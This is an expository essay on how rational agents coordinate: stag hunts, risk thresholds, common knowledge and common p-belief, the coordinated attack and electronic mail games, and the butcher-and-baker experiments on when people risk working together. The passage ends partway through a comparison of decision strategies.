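# How rational agents coordinate on a joint strategy, and why they fail when they cannot tell what others will do

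## The coordination problem and the terms it needs

A coordination problem is a situation in which people do best by fitting their choices to one another's, and more than one combination of choices would work. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase face one, and so do drivers choosing a side of the road. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described two men who row a boat in time without having promised each other anything. The modern theory dates from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have worked on it since.

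A group often does best when its members follow a joint strategy, a plan that specifies what each member does. But a rational member has reason to do their part only if they expect the others to do theirs, and the others are in the same position. In *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016) call this a circular dependence and point out that it makes coordination difficult when people cannot communicate reliably and have agreed on nothing beforehand.

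The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this circularity with a couple, Robert and Liz, who lose each other in a four-floor department store. Robert should look on the second floor only if he is fairly confident that Liz will look there, and she will look there only if she is fairly confident that he will. So Robert needs to expect that Liz expects him there, which means she must expect him to expect her there, and so on. No step in this reasoning gives him the confidence he lacked at the start.

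### A small game and its risk threshold

Two players choose at the same time, without talking, between A (join the joint plan) and B (stay safe). If both play A, each gets *a*. A player who plays A alone gets *b*, and a player who plays B gets *c* whatever the partner does. The payoffs rank *a* > *c* > *b*, so each player does best when both join and worst when joining alone.

| A player's payoff | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
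|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | *a* | *b* |
| Player plays B | *c* | *c* |

Suppose a player thinks that the partner will play A with probability *q*. Playing A is then worth *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* on average, and playing B is worth *c*. Joining is at least as good as staying out when

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* ≥ *c*, or, rearranged, *q* ≥ (*c* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

The right-hand side is the risk threshold, *p\**, which is the lowest probability of the partner joining at which joining is worth the risk. Compared with staying safe, a player who joins alone loses *c* − *b*, and a player whose partner also joins gains *a* − *c*. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

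If *a* = 1.1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, then *p\** = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A player who joins gives up a certain payoff of 1 for the chance of an extra 0.1, and should do so only if the odds that the partner will join are at least ten to one. If *a* rises to 3, *p\** falls to 1/3, and joining can make sense even when the partner will probably stay out.

A player can use this threshold to act on a belief about the partner, but not to form that belief. The partner has the same threshold and is making the same calculation, so *q* is the probability that the partner's own estimate of the first player is above *p\**. Each player's estimate therefore depends on the other's again.

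### Two equilibria

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Both playing A is an equilibrium, since a player who switched to B would lose *a* − *c*. Both playing B is an equilibrium too, since a player who switched to A would lose *c* − *b*. (There is also an odd third one, in which each player joins with probability exactly *p\**. Each then averages *c*, no better than staying safe, and the slightest change of belief tips both players towards A or towards B.)

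Best-response reasoning means working out which choice gives a player the highest payoff, given what their partner will do. A player who starts by expecting A will play A, and a partner who foresees this will also play A. The same reasoning works equally well starting from B, and leads both players to play B.

Two players may both see that A is better for everyone and still not play it. A player who doubts that the other will play A will rationally play B, even while agreeing that A would be better for both. Knowing that the other is rational does not remove this doubt, because a rational player who expects the other to play B will also play B.

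Game theorists long hoped that players with enough shared knowledge of the payoffs, and of one another's rationality, could deduce which equilibrium to expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), few researchers still defend that hope, and a simple case shows why. Two friends want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants and do not mind which. The most developed theory of how players could do this, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's from 1988, would have each friend pick at random, so they would miss each other half the time.

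People can coordinate without communicating. Schelling asked subjects to name a time and place for meeting a friend in New York without conferring, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that the fact that a place stands out is not in itself a reason to go there, because each friend still has to expect the other to go there. Her objection seems right to me as a point about pure reasoning, but Schelling's result still describes how people behave.

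### Stag hunts: the better outcome and the safer one

Game theorists call this game a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, sets the payoffs at 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone, which makes *p\** 3/4. Hume's rowers are in the same position, since the worst outcome for either man is to row while the other rests.

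Two standards for ranking equilibria can disagree in this game. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player does at least as well in it as in any other, and some do better. Hunting stag together is always payoff-dominant, because *a* is greater than *c*. Risk dominance measures how safe an equilibrium's action is when a player doesn't know what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to do either thing. That action is hunting hare whenever 2*c* > *a* + *b*, which is the same as *p\** being above one half. With Skyrms's numbers, a hunter who has no idea what the partner will do averages 2 from stag and 3 from hare.

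| *a*, *b*, *c* | Gain from joining together | Loss from joining alone | *p\** | Payoff-dominant | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 0, 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | A | B |
| 4, 0, 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | A | B |
| 3, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | A | A |

Even in the bottom row, where both standards favour A, two players will both stay out if each firmly expects the other to stay out, and their expectations will be correct.

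Theorists disagree about which standard a rational player should use. Harsanyi and Selten first favoured payoff dominance in the stag hunt, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995. Models of large populations mostly favour the safe outcome. Skyrms reports that when players adapt to what works and occasionally make random errors, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. But when players can also learn whom to hunt with, he finds that stag hunters find one another, do well, and attract imitators, provided that partnerships change faster than strategies.

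Coordination is harder in larger groups. If a plan works only when all ten people join, each person depends on the other nine. If those nine decide independently, each must be about 89% likely to join for the probability that all nine join to reach 0.33, and about 99% likely for it to reach 0.91.

### How the prisoner's dilemma differs

Some failures to cooperate have nothing to do with uncertainty about the partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, two accomplices each choose between staying silent (cooperating) and confessing (defecting). Skyrms gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 1. A player who is certain that the other will cooperate therefore does better by defecting, and so does a player who is certain that the other will defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that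 each player needs to know only their own payoffs to see this. Stag hunters lack assurance that their partner will cooperate, but such assurance would not give a player in the prisoner's dilemma a reason to cooperate.

The difference is clear when the players move in turn. If one hunter visibly does his part of the stag hunt on the first day, the other does best to do hers on the second, and he can foresee that. By contrast, Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. The farmer who is helped first gains nothing by returning the help. His neighbour foresees this and never offers it, so both lose their harvests.

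Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so that cooperation depends on trust rather than being blocked by a conflict of interest. Skyrms supposes that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a 0.6 chance of another, and that players either always defect or cooperate until the other defects. Two conditional cooperators then expect 7.5 each, and two constant defectors expect 5 each. If a conditional cooperator meets a constant defector, the cooperator expects 4 and the defector expects 7. Both matched pairs are therefore equilibria, and conditional cooperation is worth the risk if the partner is at least two-thirds likely to choose it too.

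### Private, shared and common knowledge

Players often have to coordinate based on a fact, such as the presence of a stag in the forest, and then it matters who knows that the others know it. A player has private knowledge of a fact when they know it but have no information that the other player knows it too. For example, if each student in a class hears separately that the instructor will be late and assumes that nobody else has heard, each student's knowledge is private.

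Shared knowledge of depth *n*, which philosophers usually call mutual knowledge, has *n* levels. At depth 1 everyone knows the fact, which is already true of these students. At depth 2 everyone also knows that everyone knows it. The instructor could bring this about by writing to each student separately and adding a note that he has told all the others. The levels stop there because no student knows that her classmates' messages contained the same note.

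A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A student can make it common knowledge that the instructor will be late by announcing it in front of the whole class. If E(F) means that everyone knows F, then shared knowledge of depth 2 is E(E(F)), and common knowledge is the infinite series E(F), E(E(F)), E(E(E(F))), and so on. When people can't be certain, theorists use a graded version called common p-belief, in which people hold the belief at every level with probability at least *p*.

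A fact can be obvious to each person and still not be common knowledge. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, give the example of neighbours who each watch an act of vandalism through a crack in the curtains. They also stress that a public event justifies nested beliefs of any depth, but that no finite number of levels amounts to common knowledge.

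Nobody can think through an infinite list. Lewis answered that people need only have reason to believe each level, without thinking about it. De Freitas and colleagues tested a similar idea with videos, including one in which two security guards see a coffee spill. When the characters saw the event in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants accepted that the characters could hold a belief about each other's beliefs nested eighteen deep. When each character saw it privately, 17.5% accepted this, which a perfect reasoner would never do. People therefore seem to treat public events differently from private ones, though they make a fair number of errors.

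Even if both hunters hear a horn that makes it common knowledge that the stag is there, it is still an equilibrium for both to hunt hare. The horn removes one reason for each hunter to doubt the other, but they still need another reason to expect each other to hunt stag.

### Conventions, and reasoning about the other player

A convention is one of several equally workable patterns that a group follows because its members expect each other to follow it. Driving on the right is the standard example. Each driver keeps right because the others do, and keeping left would have worked as well. Lewis's definition requires common knowledge of the pattern and of everyone's preference for conforming to it, which several later philosophers find too demanding. Seumas Miller observes that hunting hare could not be a convention under Lewis's definition, because a hare hunter does not care what anyone else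 hunts.

Conventions can also settle who does what. When a phone call drops, one person has to ring back while the other waits. If both ring, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, the call doesn't resume. A rule that the original caller rings back would solve the problem, and so would a rule that the other person does.

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. For example, someone who sees a neighbour patting her pockets on her doorstep may use it to infer that she wants to get in and thinks she has lost her keys. People can also think about what others think they think, but De Freitas and colleagues note that more than two or three such layers become notoriously hard to follow.

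Level-*k* reasoning models players who think about each other's choices only a few layers deep. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. Suppose two people are walking towards each other in a corridor. If level 0 walks straight on, level 1 steps aside, and level 2, expecting the sidestep, walks straight on.

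In the stag hunt, if level 0 picks A or B by coin toss, level 1 plays A when *p\** is below one half and B when it is above, and every higher level makes the same choice. Level 1 and above therefore all join when *a* = 3 and all stay out when *a* = 1.1. The model picks an equilibrium, but only because the modeller has assumed how level 0 plays. Ferreira, Santos and Pequito (2021), in *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination*, combine level-*k* reasoning with biased attitudes to risk in a theoretical model, and find that optimism and planning ahead both increase coordination. They suggest that people may coordinate well partly because they are biased towards doing so.

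### Where the expectation can come from

Shared expectations can come from public signals or past play. A loudspeaker announcement lets everyone hear the message and see that everyone else has heard it, unlike a series of private messages. People who have hunted stag together every week have reason to expect it next week, although a group can also come to expect a bad outcome this way.

Players can also infer their partners' plans from their actions. In inverse planning, an observer works out which goal would make those actions sensible. Team reasoning starts from the question "what should we do?" and so gives the observer a joint strategy to look for. But somebody has to move before there is anything to observe, and early moves often fit several plans.

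Finally, players may have agreed on rules or conventions beforehand, which work well among people who share them. An AI agent that has practised only with copies of itself (self-play) may have learned habits that an independently developed partner does not share, and the mismatch appears when the two have to work together (cross-play).

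## Two generals with an unreliable messenger

People who cannot make a public announcement have to rely on private messages to know what to expect of one another, and private messages can get lost. In 1978 the computer scientist Jim Gray isolated this difficulty in what is now called the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army hold hilltops on opposite sides of a valley, with the enemy between them. If both attack at the same time they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have made no plan, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured.

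Halpern and Moses (1990) prove in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that the generals can never arrange an attack, even if the messenger happens to get through every time.

Suppose the northern general sends a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. He does not know that it arrived, so he will not attack yet. The southern general realises this and sends the messenger back with a confirmation. The confirmation also arrives, but the southern general does not know that, and he knows the northern general will not attack without it. So the northern general has to confirm that he received the confirmation, and then he does not know whether this last message arrived.

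### Why no number of messages is enough

No cleverer way of exchanging messages would help. Suppose there were a procedure under which neither general ever attacks alone and both sometimes attack together. Let *d* be the smallest number of messages that arrive on any night when the procedure leads to a joint attack. Then *d* cannot be zero, because generals who have no plan and hear nothing stay in camp.

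So at least one message arrives. The general who sent the last message to arrive hears nothing afterwards, and he attacks without knowing whether it got through. Suppose the enemy had captured that messenger and any who set out after him. The sender would have seen and heard the same things, so he would still attack. Since the procedure never lets a general attack alone, the other general would have to attack too. But then both would attack with at most *d* − 1 messages delivered, which contradicts the choice of *d* as the smallest number that could produce a joint attack. The procedure therefore cannot exist.

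Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of knowledge. If a procedure guarantees that the generals only ever attack together, then a general who attacks knows that the other is attacking, knows that the other knows this about him, and so on without end. A guaranteed joint attack therefore requires common knowledge of the attack. Each delivered message adds only one level, so *k* deliveries give the generals shared knowledge of depth *k* and no more. Halpern and Moses also prove a general version. Where any message may fail to arrive, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages at all. (Two people with accurate clocks can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock, but they need no message for that.)

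Some tasks require only a finite depth of shared knowledge. In one puzzle, two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both children already knew what he announced, but neither knew that the other knew. Once they both answer "no" to his first question, each can work out that they are muddy, because a child who saw a clean forehead would have answered "yes". With *k* muddy children, the puzzle requires shared knowledge of depth *k*. The generals can reach any finite depth if enough messages get through, but no finite depth is enough for them to coordinate.

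Uncertain delay can prevent common knowledge just as message loss can. Suppose that every message arrives, either at once or after one second, and that the generals have no common clock. The northern general cannot be sure that his message has arrived until one second after he sends it. The southern general cannot tell which delay occurred, so he has to wait one second after receiving the message before he knows that the northern general is sure. Each further level of knowledge takes more time, so the generals never reach common knowledge. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, even a public announcement does not create common knowledge, because the listeners take it in at slightly different moments. They do not think this matters much in practice, because few joint actions have to be perfectly simultaneous.

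The generals' demand for certainty matters more. They act as if their risk threshold *p\** were 1, which very few people do. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, consider generals who obey whatever orders give the best result on average. Suppose that only the northern general can see whether the enemy is weak enough to attack, and that one message in ten is lost. The northern general could be ordered to attack whenever the enemy is weak, and the southern general to attack whenever he receives a message. They would then attack together on 90% of the nights when the enemy is weak. If messages are reliable enough, these are the best orders available, and the paradox seems to disappear.

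### The electronic mail game

The paradox returns when the generals can choose for themselves. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed this with two players whose computers exchange confirmations automatically. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) retells the game with generals and slightly simpler payoffs.

The enemy is either strong or weak, with equal probability, and only the northern general learns which. If the enemy is strong, the northern general's computer sends nothing. If the enemy is weak, it emails the southern general's computer. The two computers then automatically confirm each email they receive, including confirmations, until an email is lost, which happens to each email with probability *e*. Each general then sees how many emails his own computer has sent, and chooses between A (attack) and B (hold back).

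When the enemy is weak, the generals face a stag hunt: each gets *a* for a joint attack, *b* for attacking alone and *c* for holding back. When the enemy is strong, a general who attacks gets *b* whatever the other does. If the enemy is weak, the exchange can end in the following ways.

| Emails that arrive | Sent by north | Sent by south | Probability | With *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | *e* | 0.100 |
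| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1 − *e*)*e* | 0.090 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | (1 − *e*)²*e* | 0.081 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | (1 − *e*)³*e* | 0.073 |

A northern general whose computer has sent one email and received nothing knows that he is in one of the top two rows. Either his email went missing, which has probability *e*, or it arrived and the confirmation went missing, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The probability that his own email went missing is therefore

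*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*).

This is always more than one half, because an email has to arrive before its confirmation can be lost. With *e* = 0.1 it is about 0.53, so the probability that the email arrived is about 0.47. The same calculation applies further down the table, where a general has sent several emails and does not know whether the last one arrived.

Rubinstein's induction starts with the northern general, who holds back if he sees a strong enemy. A southern general who has received nothing thinks the enemy is probably strong. With *e* = 0.1, he puts the chance that the enemy is weak and the email went missing at only about 0.09, which is too low to justify an attack at any of the thresholds considered so far. He therefore holds back too.

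A northern general who knows that the enemy is weak but has received no confirmation thinks his email was lost with probability 0.53, in which case the southern general will hold back. The southern general will therefore attack with probability at most 0.47. If *p\** is higher than that, the northern general holds back. A southern general who has received one email but no reply to his confirmation is then in the same position. His confirmation was lost with probability 0.53, in which case the northern general is holding back. The argument repeats for every number of emails, so neither general ever attacks.

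Whether this happens depends on the payoffs. If *a* = 1.1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 0.91. A northern general who has received no confirmation can expect at most 0.47 × 1.1, or about 0.52, from attacking and is certain of 1 if he holds back, so coordination unravels. If *a* rises to 3, the threshold falls to 0.33, and attacking can be worth as much as 0.47 × 3, or about 1.42. There is then an equilibrium in which the northern general attacks whenever the enemy is weak and the southern general attacks if he has received at least one email. Both generals always holding back is still an equilibrium too, so coordination is possible but not guaranteed.

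Making email more reliable does not lead the generals whose threshold is 0.91 to attack. The probability that the last email arrived is (1 − *e*)/(2 − *e*), which stays below one half but approaches it as *e* shrinks. With *e* = 0.01, an average of 99 emails arrive when the enemy is weak, which gives the generals shared knowledge of depth 99, and they still hold back. When holding back is the risk-dominant choice, so that *p\** is above one half, the induction holds however small *e* becomes.

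### Two different results

Both arguments work through the messages one at a time, but they prove different things. Halpern and Moses's proof covers every possible procedure and does not depend on payoffs or on how often messages go missing, but it rules out only a guarantee that neither general will ever attack alone. Rubinstein's generals would accept some risk, and they still do not attack. His result holds only for certain payoffs, for this way of exchanging messages, and for generals who each decide in their own interest after the messages stop.

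Morris and Shin show how much depends on those conditions by changing them one at a time. They first let the generals commit in advance. With *e* = 0.05 and *a* = 1.1, a northern general who commits to attacking whenever the enemy is weak averages 0.95 × 1.1, or about 1.05, on such nights, if the southern general commits to attacking when he receives an email. This is slightly better than the 1 he gets from holding back. But if he is free to reconsider after hearing no confirmation, he thinks it slightly more likely than not that he would attack alone, so he backs out, and the southern general can foresee this.

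The outcome also depends on whether the generals' interests conflict. In the original game, a general who holds back loses nothing when the other attacks alone. Morris and Shin give each general 1 for a successful attack, −*M* for attacking alone and 0 for holding back. For *M* = 10, the threshold is again 0.91. If a general who holds back also loses 10 when the other attacks alone, his threshold drops to *M*/(2*M* + 1), or about 0.48. When the threshold is below one half and the enemy is very likely to be weak, there is an equilibrium in which the generals almost always attack together, whatever the arrangement for messages.

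A similar contrast appears when the message always arrives, either at once or one second later. Generals under orders could attack as soon as they heard, and one of them would be alone for at most a second. The result changes if each general chooses when to attack and loses more from a second of attacking alone than he gains from a second of attacking together. Morris and Shin find that the northern general then wants to wait one second longer after sending the message than the southern general waits after receiving it, while the southern general wants to wait exactly as long as the northern one. No pair of waiting times satisfies both, so neither ever attacks.

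### Common p-belief

After 99 emails, the generals still behave as if they had no common knowledge, even though they seem very close to it. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a better measure of closeness to common knowledge, based on how strongly people hold each belief rather than how many levels of belief they have.

Their measure is common *p*-belief. To define it, take the endless series of levels that makes up common knowledge, and at each level replace "everyone knows" with "everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to". Checking every level directly would take for ever. Monderer and Samet's theorem provides a shortcut through what they call *p*-evident events. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that it has happened. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*,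 state the theorem as follows, and extend it to cases with a continuous range of possible signals. An event E is common *p*-belief in a given situation exactly when

- some *p*-evident event F is true in that situation, and
- whenever F is true, everyone believes E with probability at least *p*.

In one direction, if F is true, everyone gives F a probability of at least *p*. F implies that everyone believes E to degree *p*, so everyone also gives that fact a probability of at least *p*, and repeating this step yields every further level. For the other direction, let F be the event that E is common *p*-belief. Each level of the hierarchy implies the levels below it, so people who give every level a probability of at least *p* also give at least *p* to all the levels together. F is therefore *p*-evident. When *p* = 1, common *p*-belief is essentially common knowledge.

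In the email game, let F be the event that the southern general has received at least one email. When F happens, the southern general is certain of it. The northern general may have received no confirmation, in which case he gives F a probability of 0.47 if *e* = 0.1. F is therefore 0.47-evident. When F happens, both generals also know that the enemy is weak, so the enemy's weakness is common 0.47-belief.

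No other choice of F does better. Suppose F is the event that at least ten emails have arrived. When exactly ten have arrived, the general who sent the tenth cannot tell whether it was the tenth or only the ninth that got through, so he too gives F a probability of 0.47. Any event that begins at some point in the exchange has an edge like this. Further emails add levels of knowledge without ever raising the common *p*-belief above 0.47, which is enough for a threshold of 0.33 and not enough for 0.91. (Krafft and colleagues have since turned this kind of search into an algorithm.)

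Morris and Shin compare this with a simpler arrangement in which the northern general sends one email and the southern general does not confirm it. If the email arrives, the southern general is certain that it arrived, and the northern general believes with probability 1 − *e* that it did. With *e* = 0.1, the enemy's weakness is then common 0.9-belief.

| Arrangement, with *e* = 0.1 | Highest common *p*-belief that the enemy is weak | *p\** = 0.33 | *p\** = 0.75 | *p\** = 0.91 |
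|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic confirmations without end | 0.47 | Joint attack possible | Unravels | Unravels |
| One email, no confirmation | 0.90 | Joint attack possible | Joint attack possible | Just fails |

At Skyrms's threshold of 0.75, the confirmations prevent an attack that a single email would have made possible. When the northern general expects a confirmation and none arrives, he becomes less confident that the other general will attack, whereas silence would not change his estimate if he expected no reply. At a threshold of 0.91, a single email is not quite reliable enough, but it would be if fewer than one email in eleven went missing.

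### Replies to Rubinstein

Rubinstein found his players' behaviour hard to believe. He suspected that the problem was the method of proof, since "human beings do not use mathematical induction when reasoning".

Strzalecki formalizes that suspicion as a theorem using level-*k* reasoning. Suppose that level-0 generals always attack. A level-1 northern general attacks unless he sees a strong enemy, and a level-1 southern general attacks if he has received an email. A level-2 northern general who has sent one email and heard nothing would attack alone only if his email went missing and his partner is level 1, because a level-0 partner attacks anyway. If he assigns probability *w* to his partner being level 1, his risk of attacking alone is 0.53*w*. Strzalecki's payoffs make *p\** two-thirds, so the general can accept a risk of up to one-third, and he attacks if *w* is below about 0.63.

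People's beliefs about each other's sophistication therefore matter more than the limits on their own reasoning. If every general is sure that his partner is exactly one level below him, the number of emails he needs before he attacks rises with his level, and for very sophisticated generals the unravelling is almost complete. But if even the most sophisticated generals think it likely enough that their partner is much simpler, there is a finite number of emails after which generals of every level attack. This holds even if up to a third of the generals can reason without limit, as long as those generals know how rare they are.

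The reply leaves Rubinstein's logic intact for players who are all fully rational and know it. It also depends on how level-0 players behave, because if they never attack, nobody else has to either. And it weakens as the stakes get worse. Raising *p\** from two-thirds to 0.91 lowers the ceiling on *w* from 0.63 to about 0.17, by the same arithmetic. Strzalecki cites experiments reported by Colin Camerer in which every subject with six or more messages attacked in the early rounds. With practice, subjects demanded more and more messages before attacking, until coordination became impossible. Limited reasoning may therefore explain how people play at first better than how they play with experience.

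Morris and Shin offer a different kind of reply, based on approximate common knowledge. They keep the players fully rational and accept that they will not attack in the email game, but they reject the description of the generals as having "almost" common knowledge. They argue that generals whose common *p*-belief never rises above one half are nowhere near common knowledge. When players are near it, behaviour changes smoothly. In a game with finitely many actions, if each player strictly prefers their part in an equilibrium under common knowledge, the equilibrium survives under common *p*-belief for some *p* below 1. This seems the most satisfying answer to the puzzle about depth, though it gives up the natural idea that a hundred levels of knowledge should be better than one.

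Morris and Shin also find a limit to their own answer. In their example, the generals are at peace and want to meet on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They would like to meet at the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, but either can stand anywhere along the street, and each loses the square of the distance between them. One general sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong one time in ten. Each general's best response is to move only 80% as far between his dry and wet positions as he expects the other to move. But each can move 80% as far as the other only if neither moves at all. Under any stable convention, they therefore stand at one fixed spot in all weather, unless the forecast is perfect. Approximate common knowledge is thus enough for choosing between attacking and holding back, but not for a plan that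 requires fine adjustment.

Another objection is that nobody would choose to communicate like this. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) let the players decide whether to send each message, at a cost. In one equilibrium, a single message reveals the state, and the players coordinate whenever it arrives. On this account, the induction in Rubinstein's game is correct, but coordination fails because neither general can stop the computers from sending messages. There is also an equilibrium in which the players ignore messages altogether, so being free to choose whether to send them is not enough for the players to know what to expect. *Faulty Communication* studies variations of the game and finds that Rubinstein's conclusion holds with more realistic timing and more players, and that it may hold even when players decide whether to communicate.

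People do not always choose what information they get, either. Kajii and Morris describe two people who each observe a number. Each knows only that the other's number is within a small distance of their own. Suppose that a joint plan is worthwhile only if both numbers fall within a certain range. Someone whose number is at the edge of the range thinks there is an even chance that the other's number is outside it. That doubt spreads inwards from the edge, as it spreads from one email to the next. If the distance is small but not zero, it is never common *p*-belief, for any *p* above one half, that the numbers are in range, and here there are no automatic confirmations to switch off.

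## The butcher and the baker: when people risk working together

The results about generals show what perfectly careful players would need to know before they risked a joint attack. Ordinary people may need less. Psychologists had rarely tested this, and in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Kyle Thomas, then a doctoral student at Harvard, suggests why. Altruism, in which one person gives something up to help another, is an obvious evolutionary puzzle, while cooperation that benefits both sides does not appear to be one. But people who want to cooperate still have to predict a partner who is trying to predict them, which Thomas compares to trying to "read the mind of a mind reader."

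In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker (2014) turned the coordinated attack problem into a story about two shopkeepers and paid people according to what they and their partners chose. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports a total of 1,033 participants in four experiments.

### The hot-dog game

A butcher and a baker each decide what to make that day. Working alone, the butcher sells chicken wings and the baker sells dinner rolls, and each earns a certain profit. They can also make hot dogs together, with the baker supplying the buns. Hot dogs pay better on days when their price is high, but only if both shopkeepers make them.

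In one version, a shopkeeper who works alone earns 1, and one who prepares for hot dogs while the other does not earns nothing. If both make hot dogs, each earns 1.1 when the price is high and 0.4 when it is low. On a high-price day, the game is a stag hunt with a risk threshold of 0.91.

Every participant learned that the price was high, but they learned it in different ways and heard different things about their partner. The table describes the four conditions for someone playing the baker.

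| Condition | What the baker hears | Depth of shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The messenger has not seen the butcher today and can say nothing about what he knows | None that the baker knows of |
| Secondary | The butcher knows the price, but does not know that the baker knows it | 1 |
| Tertiary | The messenger will now tell the butcher the price, and that the baker knows it, but not that the baker knows about this visit | 2 |
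| Common | A loudspeaker announces the price to both | No limit |

In the tertiary condition, each shopkeeper knows the price and knows that the other knows it, but the butcher does not know that the baker knows this about him.

### What people chose

Thomas told the Harvard Gazette that about 15% of participants tried to work together with private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* puts the first two figures slightly lower, at about 10% and just under half for both kinds of shared knowledge. Either way, far more participants tried to work together when they heard the loudspeaker, while going from secondary to tertiary knowledge had almost no effect.

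Most people who heard the loudspeaker took the risk, even though common knowledge of the price, like the horn in the stag hunt, does not determine which equilibrium to play. The announcement seems to have given them a reason to expect cooperation as well as information about the price.

At these payoffs, they were slightly too willing to join. If 85% of partners join, making hot dogs is worth 0.85 × 1.1, or about 0.94, which is less than the certain 1. A small overestimate of how many partners would join would explain this, since anyone who expected 92% to join would value joining at slightly more than 1.

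Joining with only shared knowledge is harder to justify. In the tertiary condition, the butcher is in roughly the same position as the baker in the secondary condition. He knows the price and knows that his partner knows it, but has no sign that his partner knows he knows. If about half of butchers in that position join, the baker averages 0.55 from joining. In the secondary condition, the butcher's knowledge is roughly private. If 15% of such butchers join, the baker averages 0.17. Half the participants in these two conditions joined anyway.

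The size of the payoffs seems to have mattered little. Thomas says that with private knowledge the share stayed near 15% even when the researchers varied the payouts or the number of people involved. Krafft and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, describe behaviour in the two-player experiments as payoff invariant. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which people compare their confidence with *p\**, because raising the joint profit lowers *p\** and should lead more people to work together. But the finding must be limited to the range of stakes that the experiments tried, since hardly anyone would turn down a fifty-fifty chance of a hundred times the safe profit.

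Thomas and colleagues conclude that people represent common knowledge as a distinct mental category and treat it as a reason to risk working together. They suggest that the same category could help explain public protests, hypocrisy and emotional displays such as blushing. The results fit this account but do not rule out others. Only the common-knowledge condition used a loudspeaker, so it differed from the other conditions in how people received the news as well as in what they could infer from it.

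*Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game* (Deutchman, Amir and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence that common knowledge works by making people surer of each other. Participants in groups of six had 30 cents each and could put all or none of it into a shared pot. If enough people contributed, the experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally among all six. Otherwise, the contributors lost their money. Participants contributed more often when everyone knew that everyone knew how many contributors were needed than when they alone knew the number for certain. Their predictions of how many others would contribute, and their confidence in those predictions, helped explain the difference.

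Not every version of that game was a pure test of trust. When all six had to contribute, a player could turn 30 cents into 60 if the other five joined but would lose everything if any of them did not. Contributing was then worth the risk if the chance of all five joining was at least one half, which requires each to be about 87% likely to join if they decide independently. When four contributors were enough, a player gained by contributing only if exactly three others did. When two were enough, a player never gained by contributing, so some of the contributions must have come from generosity or confusion. Deutchman (2023), in *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, finds that children also use common knowledge to solve coordination problems by the age of six.

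### Four strategies for deciding whether to join

Thomas and colleagues did not specify a model that predicts how likely someone is to join, given a message. Krafft and colleagues compared four such models, two of which use common *p*-belief, the graded version of common knowledge.

A player following the rational *p*-belief strategy joins only if they believe, with probability at least *p\**, that the high price is common *p\**-belief. If both players follow it, neither gains by switching strategies, as long as *p\** is above the initial probability of a high price and news of the price is always reliable. A player who meets this condition for joining believes with probability at least *p\** that their partner meets it too, so joining is worth the risk.

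The matched *p*-belief strategy adds probability matching, a habit psychologists have observed in many kinds of decision. Suppose a light flashes on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%. Someone who always guesses left is right 70% of the time, but many people guess left only about 70% of the time, which makes them right just 58% of the time. Matching can still be sensible if a person judges the odds by imagining a few possible outcomes and imagining more takes too much effort. In the hot-dog game, a player who matches joins with a probability equal to the highest level of common *p*-belief they perceive, so with common 0.5-belief they join half the time.

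The payoffs do not appear in this rule, so it reproduces the payoff invariance. It also stretches the idea of probability matching somewhat, because common 0.5-belief concerns the players' beliefs about each other and does not mean that joining has a 50% chance of being the better choice.

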